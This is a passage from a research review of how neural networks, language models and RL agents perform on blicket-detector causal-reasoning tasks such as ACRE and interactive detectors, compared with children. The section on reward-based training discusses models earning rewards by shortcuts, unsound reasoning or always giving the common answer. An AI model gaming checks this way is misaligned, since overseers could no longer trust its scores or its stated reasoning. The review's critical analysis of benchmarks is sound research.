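| NS-Opt | compositional | 92.5 | 76.1 | 88.3 | 13.5 | 69.0 |
| NS-Opt | systematic | 94.7 | 88.4 | 82.8 | 16.1 | 67.4 |
| Aloe | compositional | 97.1 | 90.8 | 96.8 | 78.8 | 91.8 |
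| Aloe | systematic | 97.2 | 71.2 | 99.0 | 94.5 | 93.9 |
| LRR | compositional | 99.9 | 92.8 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 98.2 |
| LRR | systematic | 99.9 | 97.0 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 99.2 |

A bias towards "undetermined" can't explain Aloe's backward-blocking scores. On the compositional split, Aloe got about 96 percent of the other queries right, so it wrongly answered "undetermined" to at most about 4 percent of them. Ding and colleagues concluded that Aloe refutes the idea that neural networks can only find correlations. They are right if that idea means networks can only tally, because tallying fails almost completely on two of the four query types.

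Aloe's indirect score on the systematic split, 71.2 percent, is strange, though. It is below NS-Opt's and far below the co-occurrence baseline's 99.3 percent. From the compositional split to the systematic split, Aloe's accuracy fell 20 points on indirect queries and rose 16 on backward blocking. The two types are similar. In both, the machine lit every time the queried object was on it, but another object was always there too, and the answer depends on whether that other object lights the machine alone. A network that simply became more likely to answer "undetermined" when the number of lit images changed would do worse on indirect queries and better on backward blocking. Accuracy figures can't confirm this explanation, because they don't show which wrong answer Aloe gave.

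Ding and colleagues also argue that a network needs both object representations and attention, the mechanism transformers use to relate items to each other. NS-Opt had object representations and CNN-BERT had attention, and both did badly, but they also differ from Aloe in many other ways. The researchers ran a cleaner test on CLEVRER, a benchmark about videos of colliding objects. When they replaced MONet's object representations with ordinary image features, Aloe's accuracy on the benchmark's hardest questions, about what would have happened otherwise, fell from 75.6 to 32.4 percent.

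### How much of the difficulty was vision?

Aloe still needed a separately trained network to find the objects. *Towards A Unified Neural Architecture for Visual Recognition and Reasoning* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2023) combined object detection and reasoning in one network. Its first half condenses each image into a few lists of numbers, and its second half produces an answer from them. The researchers trained it to detect objects before training it on ACRE. On the compositional split, it scored 67.3 percent after learning to locate every object in CATER-like scenes, including hidden ones; 81.7 percent after learning to locate only the visible ones; and 83.8 percent after learning to detect objects in ordinary photographs. The causal task was the same each time, so changing only the visual training moved the score by more than 16 points.

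Sun and colleagues got better results without any object labels. They first trained their network on 9,304 CATER videos. It condensed some frames of each video into a few lists of numbers and used those to fill in missing patches of other frames, which is hard to do without keeping track of what is in the scene. After further training on ACRE, the network scored 93.0 percent on the ordinary split, 93.3 percent on the compositional split and 92.6 percent on the systematic split. Without the CATER training, the same design scored between 38.6 and 38.8 percent on all three, barely more than it would have by always giving the most common answer.

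Bhattacharyya and colleagues took a more direct approach with LRR, which connects OPT-125M, a small language model, to a network that processes video. During training, after a random 30 percent of the images, LRR had to list the objects in view, giving each object the same number whenever it reappeared, and report whether the machine was on. It didn't have to do this during the test. LRR beat Aloe by 6.5 points on the compositional split and 5.3 points on the systematic split.

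The researchers then removed one component at a time. Without the object-listing exercises, LRR fell to 38.1 percent on the compositional split and 36.5 percent on the systematic split, although it still had the language model and the same labelled queries. It then scored highest on backward-blocking queries, at 50.0 and 55.3 percent, which looks like the "undetermined" bias again. Using a language model ten times larger made no real difference, with scores of 98.2 and 99.0 percent.

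LRR scored lower, at 87.7 and 88.0 percent, when its language model started from random settings instead of having already learned from text. Accuracy fell most on indirect queries, to about 58 percent. Bhattacharyya and colleagues attribute the difference to the text-trained model's reasoning abilities. That is possible, but prior training can also make a network easier to train on something else. Indirect queries are the rarest type, at about 12 percent of the total, so they give a network starting from scratch the fewest examples to learn from.

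The main obstacle for networks trained on the answers was recognising objects. Designs that had scored at chance became highly accurate once they could tell that a cube in one picture was the same cube in another, and they learned the rest from a few thousand labelled problems. This fits with the short procedure needed to solve ACRE. Trouble recognising objects doesn't explain why the 2021 hybrids failed, because they started from lists of detected objects and still couldn't recognise a tie.

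### What the changed test problems rule out

The compositional split tests whether a network has merely memorised how particular objects look. This test is weaker than it seems for Aloe and the network of Sun and colleagues, because both learned to process images from CATER, which uses the same family of rendered objects. Their training may therefore have already included the combinations that ACRE keeps out of its training problems. The version that Luo and colleagues pretrained on photographs did not have this advantage and still reached 83.8 percent.

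The systematic split guards against a different shortcut, relying on how many context images usually show a lit machine. Aloe's uneven scores suggest that this change had some effect. But neither change made the test much harder overall. Sun and colleagues' network did about equally well on all three splits, and NS-Opt did slightly better on the two altered splits than on the ordinary one.

Many other things stay the same between training and test. There are always six context images and three possible answers. About 27 percent of the queries are undetermined in every split, so a network that learns in training how often to give that answer can keep the same rate at test. Most importantly, the machine always follows the OR rule. The first step of the procedure would be wrong on an AND machine. ACRE therefore cannot distinguish a network that can recognise an AND machine, as Lucas and colleagues'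 four-year-olds could, from one that always assumes the OR rule.

The amount of training also differs enormously. For the final test, Sun and colleagues trained their network on 32,000 labelled queries, each presented 500 times, for a total of 16 million presentations. In the original backward-blocking experiment, a child saw three demonstrations with A and B. This comparison is a little unfair to the network, because the child already had years of experience with objects and switches, and the network gets only six demonstrations of each new problem to work out which objects are blickets. The network learned how to use those six from the 16 million presentations, whereas the children came to the experiment with some way of using three and didn't first have to be shown thousands of correct answers.

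Ding and colleagues warn that hidden biases in the data may keep benchmarks like these from measuring what they are supposed to. They found such a bias in CLEVRER. About 47 percent of its questions about what would happen without a certain object concern an object that never hits anything, so removing it changes nothing. A program that only describes what happened can also answer about 45 percent of the others. On the remaining questions, Aloe scored 59.8 percent, which is still well above chance but much lower than its score of about 75 percent on the full set.

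A similar check on ACRE would be to train a network on the query images with the context images removed. Under an OR rule, a query with more objects is more likely to light the machine, so the network might do better than always giving the most common answer, without seeing any evidence. The code that generates the problems is public, so this would be easy to try. Sun and colleagues' unprepared network had all the images and labels and still learned almost nothing beyond giving the most common answer, which is some indirect evidence that the query images alone don't help much. But a network that can't recognise objects may not be able to count them either.

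*Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (Gendron, Bao and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for vision by rewriting ACRE's images as text and as strings of symbols for language models.

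## Language models given the evidence in writing

A model that reads the trials as text does not have to recognise objects, which was the problem that held back the picture networks. A phrase such as "red rubber cube" is the same every time. Language models still did badly on written blicket puzzles in 2023, partly because they often failed to give a usable answer. Since then the puzzles have also been used as training material, which makes good scores harder to interpret. In all the blicket tests below, the model reads a fixed record of trials and does not choose any itself.

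### LaMDA and the Zerpdas

In *Comparing Machines and Children*, Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023) gave twelve classic experiments from developmental psychology to LaMDA, a conversational language model from Google. They typed the experimenter's lines and described any puppets or machines in words. Three of the experiments were about causes: one with gears, the original blicket task, and Lucas and colleagues' task with AND and OR machines. In pilot runs LaMDA had cited published blicket papers, so the researchers renamed the blickets "Zerpdas" and changed other names and colours.

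They ran each task ten times. Four people, two of them blind coders, scored the replies from 0 to 5:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | failed a control question, or gave an irrelevant or made-up reply |
| 1 | sensible reply, but under 25% correct |
| 2 | 25–49% correct |
| 3 | 50–74% correct |
| 4 | 75–99% correct |
| 5 | all correct, as good as a child |

LaMDA averaged 4.33 on social and moral understanding, 2.91 on perception, 2.86 on working out what other people believe, and 1.34 on causal reasoning. The causal score is the mean of eight conditions. LaMDA scored 3.42 and 2.02 on the two with gears, and between 0.44 and 1.12 on the six with blickets, which averaged 0.88.

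LaMDA averaged 0.88 out of 5. A sensible reply earns 1 even if it is wrong, so some of LaMDA's replies must have scored 0, and the average doesn't mean that 18 percent of its answers were right. Someone who answered yes-or-no questions at random would average somewhere near 3. LaMDA scored far lower because it often didn't answer the question. It produced outlandish internet links, and when the researchers asked which objects were Zerpdas, it confidently named a bright blue wig.

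The blicket scores therefore show that LaMDA couldn't take part in the experiment, but not whether it counted coincidences or expected an OR machine. When the prompt supplied a hypothesis, LaMDA scored slightly higher on the OR version than on the AND version (0.92 versus 0.76). Without a hypothesis, it scored higher on the AND version (1.12 versus 0.44).

Kosoy and colleagues suggested that causal learning may require exploring the real world and may not be possible from language alone. But children in these blicket experiments mostly watch an adult place the objects, so any benefit from exploring would have to come from their earlier experience. That is possible, but one model's replies about wigs are weak evidence for it. The gear results are a little more informative. LaMDA did better when one gear pushed another than when two gears had to push each other, while children had accepted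 either arrangement if the evidence supported it. The researchers took this as a sign that LaMDA relied on the kinds of causal relation most common in text.

### ACRE in words and in numbers

*Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* gave several language models two versions of ACRE. One described each picture in ordinary words, and the other replaced it with a list of numbers that stood for the objects and the light. The models had to choose among the usual three answers. The table gives the percentage correct for five of the nine general-purpose models.

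| Model | Words | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 37.1 | 0.0 |
| Text-Davinci-3 | 9.8 | 42.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 18.4 | 44.5 |
| GPT-4 | 27.2 | 51.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-β | 10.6 | 51.6 |
| Random choice | 33 | 33 |

GPT-2 did best on the version in words, although it is by far the oldest of the five. Always choosing the most common answer scores 37.3 percent on ACRE's ordinary split, so GPT-2 may have been doing little more than repeating one answer.

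GPT-4 scored below chance on the same version. The models had to write out their answers, and nonsensical or empty replies counted as errors. A score of 27 percent could therefore reflect bad reasoning, or somewhat better reasoning combined with many unusable replies.

The numerical version gives a better idea of what GPT-4 could do, because it contains the same facts and GPT-4 scored 24 points higher on it. Seven of the nine models scored higher on this version. The researchers suggest that the wording may have added distractions or harmful biases. Still, 51 percent isn't impressive, since counting coincidences scores about 47 percent on the picture version.

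GPT-4 did worse when asked to reason step by step before answering, scoring 21.4 percent on words and 39.4 percent on numbers. In these runs, the GPT models did disproportionately well on backward-blocking questions in words, but not in numbers. This looks like the bias towards "undetermined" that several picture networks had shown.

The researchers concluded that language models of this kind may lack fundamental properties needed for abstract reasoning. The ACRE results only weakly support this broad claim, because changing the notation raised GPT-4's score from below chance to well above it.

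### A written problem, solved by elimination

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Gym*, turned ACRE into one of more than 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. They print a very easy example, in which the question is about an object that has already lit the machine by itself. A better one appears in work by Jain and Rappazzo (2025), in *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens*, who used the same generator. Its six trials are:

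1. Brown rubber cube: off.
2. Grey rubber cylinder: on.
3. Both of these together: on.
4. Red rubber cylinder, blue metal cylinder, grey metal cube, brown metal cube, purple rubber cube and blue rubber cube: on.
5. Purple rubber cube, red rubber cylinder and blue rubber cube: on.
6. Grey metal cube, brown metal cube and red rubber cylinder: off.

What happens if the blue rubber cube goes on alone?

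The machine follows the OR rule, so any object on it when it stays dark is not a blicket. Trial 1 eliminates the brown rubber cube, and trial 6 eliminates the grey metal cube, the brown metal cube and the red rubber cylinder. Since the red cylinder is not a blicket, only the purple and blue rubber cubes could have lit the machine in trial 5. At least one of them is a blicket, but no trial distinguishes them, so the answer is "undetermined". If the question were about both cubes together, the answer would be "on".

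Eight objects can be divided into blickets and non-blickets in 256 ways, six of which fit the evidence. The blue rubber cube is a blicket in four of the six, so "on" is the better guess. Counting how often the machine lit up with the cube on it also favors "on", because it lit up both times. ACRE marks that guess as an error.

Jain and Rappazzo print three answers to this problem from models trained on such puzzles. One model referred to a black rubber cube that isn't in the problem, wrote that cubes in general tend to activate the machine, and answered "on". Another wrote that it was unclear whether the blue cube would work, but still answered "on". The third correctly wrote that there wasn't enough evidence, but its final answer was "offetermined".

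### Turning the test into an exercise

Kosoy and colleagues chose LaMDA partly because it had not been trained on human feedback. They worried that such training might remove the mistakes they wanted to see. Reasoning Gym, by contrast, uses the puzzles themselves as a source of feedback.

The method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means that a program checks each answer and the model gets a reward if it is right. In the version that Jain and Rappazzo used, the model writes several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt then gets a score

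A = (r − μ) / σ,

where r is its own reward, μ is the average reward of the group, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely.

Suppose a model makes five attempts at the blue cube problem. Two end in "undetermined" and get a reward of 1, and three end in "on" and get 0. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives about +1.22 for each correct attempt and −0.82 for each wrong one. If all five attempts end in "on", they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from it.

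The checker looks only at the final answer, so an attempt that eliminates the objects one by one gets the same reward as one that invents a black cube and guesses correctly. Over many problems, training should favor careful reasoning because it is right more often. But training also reinforces any habit that beats the model's current average, including giving the most common answer every time. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), which uses 40 other tasks from Reasoning Gym, raises the general concern that a model can learn to get answers right even if its written reasoning is unsound or did not produce the answer.

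ACRE is especially vulnerable to models earning rewards without solving the problem. Stojanovski and colleagues wanted their tasks to have many possible answers, to discourage this, and to have adjustable difficulty. ACRE has three possible answers and, in their evaluation, no difficulty settings. The two printed examples also share a layout. The first three trials test a pair of objects separately and then together, the fourth puts a larger set on the machine, and the last two test parts of that set. In both examples the third and fourth results follow from the others, so a model could learn to skip them. Each problem uses new objects, which stops a model from memorising particular answers, but it could still learn a routine that works only for this layout and the OR rule.

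Jain and Rappazzo trained Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba, on ACRE and other Reasoning Gym tasks. A language model normally chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their method instead feeds a blend of several likely tokens back into the model while it is reasoning, so it doesn't have to choose just one. The printed reasoning shows only the most likely token at each step, which helps explain why some of it is garbled. The table gives ACRE accuracy after training, in percent.

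| Model size | Ordinary training | Best blended version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 38.5 | 42.7 |
| 3 billion parameters | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| 7 billion parameters | 59.9 | 67.4 |

After ordinary training, the smallest model did about as well as always giving the most common answer. Generating 20 attempts per problem instead of five didn't help, and the model scored 38.2 percent. Larger models did better, and blending helped at every size, but the small gaps may not be reliable. A test of 100 problems has a sampling error of about five points, and the researchers report only the highest-scoring saved version of the model (the "best checkpoint") from each run. The figures compare trained models only with one another, so they don't show how much the training added.

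Even the best trained model's score of 67.4 percent is hard to interpret. On the picture version, a model can score 64 percent by copying the result of a matching trial when there is one and answering "undetermined" otherwise. If the written problems have a similar mix of questions, the best trained model did only slightly better than this shortcut would. Separate scores for the four types of question would show whether it was using something similar.

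Once a model has practised on a test, its score on kinds of problem it hasn't practised becomes more informative. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* describes a LLaMA2 model trained on written RAVEN puzzles, which involve completing a pattern of shapes. After training on puzzles with one shape per picture, the model got 97.7 percent right on new puzzles of the same kind and 55.7 percent on puzzles with four shapes per picture. It had got only 7.3 percent of the four-shape puzzles right before training, so some of what it learned carried over, though the researchers stress the drop between one shape and four. The equivalent for ACRE would be to train a model on OR machines and test it on AND machines.

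Other researchers keep the puzzles out of training. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 100 games drawn with text characters and then tested it on Reasoning Gym. It scored 63.48 percent, higher than the same model before this training and higher than versions trained on mathematics or code. This design can show that a skill transfers, but the score is an average over many kinds of puzzle, so we can learn little from it about blickets in particular.

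### Eleven questions per task

Dhole (2026), in *BabyReasoningBench*, tested two models that use the GPT-2 design but were trained on very little text. One learned from 10 million words and the other from 100 million, including transcripts of adults talking with children.

The benchmark covers 19 tasks from developmental psychology. Dhole had GPT-5.2, a large OpenAI model, write one multiple-choice question for each task from a short description. After checking these questions, Dhole had GPT-5.2 write ten variants of each, then reviewed and lightly edited the variants. This gave 11 questions per task, or 209 in all.

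Dhole scores the small models without having them write an answer. For each option, Dhole adds up the log probabilities that the model assigns to the option's tokens, given the question, and counts the option with the highest total as the model's choice. This method always produces a valid answer, but it tends to favour short options because every extra token lowers the total. Dhole tried to keep the options similar in length but didn't require it.

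| Task | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Blicket inference | 7 of 11 (63.6%) | 8 of 11 (72.7%) |
| Control of variables | 5 of 11 (45.5%) | 3 of 11 (27.3%) |
| Exploration when evidence is confounded | 6 of 11 (54.5%) | 4 of 11 (36.4%) |
| Learning causal structure | 9 of 11 (81.8%) | 2 of 11 (18.2%) |
| All 19 tasks | 109 of 209 (52.2%) | 112 of 209 (53.6%) |

Each question is worth nine percentage points. With the larger training set, the model therefore answered one more question correctly on blickets and two fewer on each of the next two tasks. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites the blicket result as evidence that small models improve with scale, but a difference of one question can't support that. Over the whole benchmark, training on ten times as much text changed the score by three questions.

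The scores aren't clearly better than guessing either. If each question had two options, a guesser would get at least 7 of 11 right more than a quarter of the time.

Only the causal structure task shows a large difference, and there the model with more training did much worse. But the task's eleven questions are variants of one question, so they are not independent tests. A slight preference for a phrase that appears in most of the correct options, or most of the wrong ones, can change a model's score a lot without any change in how it reasons about causes.

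The multiple-choice format also changes what some of the tasks measure. Schulz and Bonawitz watched whether children would choose to play with a confusing toy and press its levers separately, while a model only has to select one sentence over another. Dhole acknowledges that the blicket questions test the use of indirect evidence but not the difference between AND and OR machines.

### What is known about stronger models

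Dhole calls most of these tasks trivial for modern frontier models once they are put into words, and presents the benchmark as a tool for studying small models. The experiment included only the two small models, so the claim about frontier models is Dhole's judgement. GPT-5.2 wrote questions that needed only minor edits, but it could have drawn on published descriptions of the experiments. The judgement is still plausible for the blicket questions, since the ACRE problem above can be solved by elimination in a few lines, and a model only needs to keep track of eight names and apply one rule.

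Published scores on the written puzzles do not cover the most recent models. The newest large models that Stojanovski and colleagues tested on the Reasoning Gym tasks, which include ACRE, date from early 2025: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick. On the library's hard settings, o3-mini averaged 63.5 percent over all tasks, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59.5 percent, and Llama 4 Maverick, which was not specially trained to reason as those two were, averaged 41.5 percent. These averages include tasks much harder than ACRE, such as solving Rubik's cubes scrambled with at least 25 moves, so they are a poor guide to how well the models do on ACRE.

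If Dhole is right about frontier models, the strong form of Kosoy and colleagues' suggestion is wrong, because models that learned mostly from text can make these inferences without having explored a physical machine. A weaker form could still be true, because exploration may matter more for deciding which trial to run next, which is much harder than interpreting six finished trials.

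## Trained agents in interactive versions

A program that can only read finished trials sometimes has to answer "undetermined", but one that can put objects on the machine itself can run more trials to find the answer. In the written problem about the blue rubber cube, putting that cube on alone would be enough, much as Schulz and Bonawitz's preschoolers resolved the ambiguity of their box by pressing each lever separately. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) calls this hypothesis-driven exploration, which means thinking of possible explanations first and then choosing the action most likely to distinguish between them.

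Starting in 2022, researchers built interactive blicket machines to test whether programs could learn to explore like this. Most of the programs were reinforcement learning agents trained from scratch rather than built on a trained language model.

### Children at a virtual detector

Lucas and colleagues had shown that children can learn an AND rule from demonstrations chosen by an experimenter. Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, asked whether children can produce the evidence themselves. They tested 85 children aged four and five at a science museum. The detector was on a screen with three objects, two of them blickets. A child could place any combination of objects on the detector and press a check mark to see whether it lit up.

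Each child first watched videos of two other machines, one striped and one with polka dots. For about half the children, the videos showed that one machine followed an OR rule and the other an AND rule. For the rest, the videos left the rules unclear. The experimenter then introduced the third machine, said that it could work like either of the others, and let the child experiment until she had nothing more to try. The table gives averages for each group.

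| Videos | New machine | Tests | Different combinations | Seconds to first light | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rules | AND | 12.7 | 5.4 | 24 | 165 |
| Both rules | OR | 15.4 | 5.4 | 12 | 192 |
| Unclear | AND | 12.2 | 3.9 | 22 | 209 |
| Unclear | OR | 9.0 | 3.7 | 12 | 182 |

The children kept testing for minutes after they first got the light to come on, so turning it on wasn't their only goal. Among those who had seen both rules, 71 percent gathered enough evidence to work out which objects were blickets, compared with 32 percent of the others. However, the children made many mistakes when identifying blickets, though they called real blickets "blickets" more often than they called the third object one. In the group that had seen both rules and then got an AND machine, this difference wasn't statistically significant.

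Kosoy and colleagues compared the children with two ideal learners that consider eleven ways the machine could work. Seven are OR rules, one for each possible set of blickets. The other four are AND rules, in which it takes two blickets to activate the machine, and either two or all three objects are blickets. Each test gives at most one bit of information, so telling eleven equally likely possibilities apart takes at least log₂ 11, or about 3.46, tests on average. The learner that plans ahead needs an average of 3.55 tests. The other, which picks the most informative test at each step, needs 3.72.

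Both start with a single object. That object would light the machine under four of the eleven possibilities, so testing it gives about 0.95 bits of information. Putting all three objects on the machine would give no information, because it would light up under all eleven.

By this standard, the children tested inefficiently. Those who had seen both rules tried more than five combinations, and 29 percent of them still didn't have enough evidence. But the ideal learners know the eleven possibilities from the start, and a child may be considering others. About two-thirds of the children tried the same objects in a different order, and about 18 percent checked the machine with nothing on it. If order might matter, there are 15 ways to place one or more of the three objects on the machine, rather than seven ways. If the machine might be unreliable, it also makes sense to repeat a test.

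The researchers favour this explanation, though they base it on reading individual children's sequences of tests. It fits poorly with the finding that children who had seen both rules tried different orders as often as the others did, since the videos should have narrowed down their ideas.

Kosoy and colleagues also point out a problem with training an agent to explore like a child. If the agent gets a reward whenever the machine lights up, its best policy is to put all three objects on the machine every time, so it learns nothing about which ones are blickets. Rewarding it for identifying the blickets would instead produce something like the ideal learners, which have no reason to try different orders.

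### The same machine for programs

Later that year, *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (Kosoy, Chan and colleagues, 2022) turned the detector into a training environment. The agents received the objects as numbered items rather than pictures, so they didn't have to learn to recognize them visually. On each turn, an agent could test a combination or stop exploring and take a quiz. In the quiz, the agent said whether each object was a blicket, gaining a point for each right answer and losing one for each wrong answer, so the highest possible reward with three objects was 3.

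The researchers trained agents with two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO2, for up to three million steps. Agents with memory did clearly better than those without, as expected, because the quiz depends on earlier results. PPO2 usually learned faster than A2C.

The researchers then held some rules out of training. Some agents trained only on AND machines or only on OR machines and then were tested on both. Others trained on all but one of the possible rules of a given kind. None performed well on the held-out rules. Agents that had trained on both kinds of machine could quickly tell AND from OR but couldn't work out exactly which objects were blickets.

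Kosoy and colleagues concluded that the agents had mostly memorised the patterns they trained on. They also caution, reasonably, that there may have been too few rules for the agents to learn anything more general. With three objects, for example, an AND machine can require A and B, A and C, or B and C. If training leaves out the machine that requires B and C, then A is a blicket on every AND machine the agent meets. One test of A and B together then identifies the other blicket, which is B if the machine lights up and C if it doesn't.

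That strategy never fails in training, but on the held-out machine it gives the answer "A and C", which is wrong about two of the three objects. The training is confounded in the psychologists' sense because object A is always a blicket, so an agent that fails this way has drawn a reasonable conclusion from misleading experience.

A much simpler method, tabular Q-learning, learned all the training rules in an average of 70 practice rounds. It stores a value for each action after each history of results and picks the action with the highest value. The researchers didn't test it on held-out rules, because its table can't generalise to histories that didn't occur in training.

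Other agents learned by imitating recorded play. Behaviour cloning, which simply copies the recorded actions, earned between −0.16 and 0.22 points, where random yes-or-no answers would average zero. A decision transformer, which learns to predict the reward that will follow each action, earned 0.16 after training on random play. Random play has a 1 − 1/2ᵗ chance of reaching the quiz within t steps, so it usually gets there after very few tests. When the researchers forced five steps of exploration before the quiz, the reward rose to 2.06, and fifteen steps raised it to 2.37. The decision transformer could therefore use evidence fairly well once forced exploration provided enough of it.

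The same researchers also tested two language models, GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, though this test is now mainly of historical interest. The models read all the results in writing, so they had nothing to explore. When the text showed both rules, GPT-3 identified the new machine's rule, but on the OR machine it named six wrong objects along with the right one. PaLM got everything right after two worked examples, although its prompt stated how many blickets each kind of machine needs. When the earlier demonstrations were ambiguous, only one of six reported answers named exactly the right objects. The researchers reported only one answer per condition, so these results are little more than anecdotes.

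### Nine objects and a limited number of tests

An agent in Kosoy and colleagues' environment had 25 steps to test three objects, which can form only seven combinations, so it hardly needed to choose its tests. *Interactive Visual Reasoning under Uncertainty* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) made the choice matter by using nine objects, which form 511 combinations, and giving the agent at most ten steps.

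One to four of the objects are blickets, and the machine follows the OR rule. The agent first sees four panels, each showing one to four randomly chosen objects on the machine and whether it lit up. The panels usually leave the status of several objects unknown. The agent then proposes tests, and after each result it states its belief about every object as a number between 0 and 1. In a sample dialogue from Xu and colleagues, the four panels count towards the ten steps, leaving six for the agent's own tests.

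An agent earns 20 points for getting all nine objects right and loses a point for every step at which it hasn't. It also loses up to a point per step if its beliefs don't match the evidence. To measure the mismatch, the environment lists every assignment of blickets consistent with the results so far and works out how often each object is a blicket in that list. It then compares those figures with the agent's beliefs, using the Jensen–Shannon distance

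D = √(½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)),

where p is the agent's distribution, q is the correct one, and m is their average. The distance is 0 when they agree and 1 when they have nothing in common. Take a single object that is a blicket in half of the remaining assignments. An agent that is certain it's a blicket has a distance of about 0.56, even if the guess later turns out to be right. An agent that says 0.5 has a distance of zero. The scoring therefore rewards an agent for admitting uncertainty, in finer steps than ACRE's "undetermined".

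The table shows the percentage of puzzles each solver got completely right, first from the panels alone and then by the end.

| Solver | Panels only | With tests | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33.3 | 98.1 | 12.70 |
| Exact search, one object per test | 1.5 | 83.8 | 9.39 |
| Trained agent (DDPG) with memory | 13.6 | 46.0 | −0.29 |
| One object per test, no search | 3.5 | 43.6 | −1.69 |
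| Naive Bayes, random tests | 15.6 | 43.0 | −3.78 |
| Exact search, random tests | 1.8 | 34.2 | −1.87 |
| Trained agent (DDPG) without memory | 22.5 | 32.5 | −3.70 |
| Trained agent (PPO) | 6.9 | 28.6 | −5.85 |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 26 | −7.88 |
| Random beliefs and tests | 0.9 | 1.9 | −14.14 |

The 54 human participants were from Peking University, and all but one solved the puzzle. Naive Bayes is a simple classifier, much cruder than the Bayesian learner of Griffiths and colleagues. The exact-search programs are closer to that learner because they assume the OR rule and track every assignment that could still be true.

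The most useful comparison is between the two search programs, which draw the same conclusions from the same results and differ only in how they choose tests. One solves 84 percent of the puzzles and the other 34 percent, so a program that reasons perfectly can still fail if it chooses tests badly. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Shen (2026) found a similar weakness in language model agents and traced 94 percent of attributed errors in the simpler setting to experiment design.

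The best trained agent barely beat the program that tests one object at a time and draws no conclusions about the others. The agent without memory solved 22.5 percent of the puzzles from the panels alone, so its tests added only ten percentage points. Xu and colleagues suspect that the agent with memory had picked up biases in how the puzzles are generated, since it solved some of them without testing anything. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people also solved a third of the puzzles from the panels alone.

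The agent with memory usually tested three to five objects at once in the early steps, and fewer later. Whether this is sensible depends on the number of blickets. Ignoring the panels, if one of the nine objects is a blicket, a test of four objects gives about 0.99 bits on average, compared with 0.50 for a test of one. If three are blickets, the four-object test gives only 0.53 bits, compared with 0.92 for the single-object test, because the machine nearly always lights up when four objects are tested. This may explain why, in the cases Xu and colleagues examined, the DDPG agent solved puzzles with few blickets but often failed when there were more. It also repeated tests, which gives no information if the machine is reliable.

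Agents trained on pictures instead of symbols solved fewer than 1 percent of the puzzles, so recognising the objects was an obstacle here too.

When Xu and colleagues reduced the puzzle to seven objects with at most three blickets, the accuracy of the DDPG agent without memory rose from 32.5 to 90.1 percent. They warn that agents can use shortcuts in the smaller puzzle, because random tests or tests of one object at a time can remove much of the uncertainty. If the agent has six tests for seven objects, it needs little skill in choosing what to test.

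### Routines without beliefs about causes

An interactive test can show whether an agent has learned to seek evidence. If the agent's accuracy rises as it experiments, and rises less when random experiments replace its own, its choice of experiments contributes to the improvement. It is much harder to tell whether the agent understands why those experiments help.

In Kosoy and colleagues' three-object environment, a program could always test A, B and C separately and then each of the three pairs. Those six results distinguish all eleven possibilities, so the program could look up the answer in a table with eleven rows. It would get a perfect score without adapting any test to an earlier result or representing the idea that blickets make the machine light up. As with the written puzzles, it would earn the same reward as a program that reasons about causes.

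Xu and colleagues' limit on tests makes a complete list like this impossible, but a simple routine still does well if the program knows the rule. The search program scored 84 percent by testing one object at a time. Control of variables is also a routine, so following one isn't a fault in itself, but it can become a problem when conditions change. If a learner tested nine objects one at a time on an AND machine, the machine would stay dark every time and give no clue about which were blickets. A learner who understood why the routine had worked before would start trying pairs. The environment has no AND machines, so its scores can't show which agents would make that switch.

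Testing agents on rules held out of training is a better check. Leaving a rule out removes a row from the lookup program's table, so the program has no answer when that pattern of results appears.

### Later attempts to generalise

An earlier experiment suggests that a lack of variety was part of the problem in 2022. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019), Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues trained agents on networks of five variables that could raise or lower one another. They kept 408 of the 59,049 possible networks for testing. One variable was always hidden and could be a common cause of others, so the agents also faced confounding in the statistical sense. In the interventional version, an agent had four steps to set variables and observe the effects. The environment then forced one variable to a low value, and the agent had to pick the variable that would end up highest.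 The agents learned to choose informative interventions and to reason about networks they had not seen in training.

Imitation can also work, although it did badly on the blicket machine. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained agents to copy an expert that changed each of five variables in turn and then used the results to raise the value of a chosen variable. Variable D never affected variable E in training, but the agents still earned close to the maximum reward in a test where E depended mainly on D. Their choices were closer to the expert's than to those of four simpler strategies, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value.

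Lampinen and colleagues note that the exploration phase was easy to learn because it was a fixed sequence. The agents mainly carried over the ability to use the results. In a second experiment with ten variables, the agents learned to test only the five marked as relevant, including sets of five that they had never seen marked together. This was more flexible than following a fixed sequence, but the agents still relied on the marks to know which variables to test.

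In *Amortized Active Causal Induction with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Annadani, Tigas and colleagues (2024) trained a program that adapts each intervention to earlier results. It also worked with more variables than in training and with new types of intervention.

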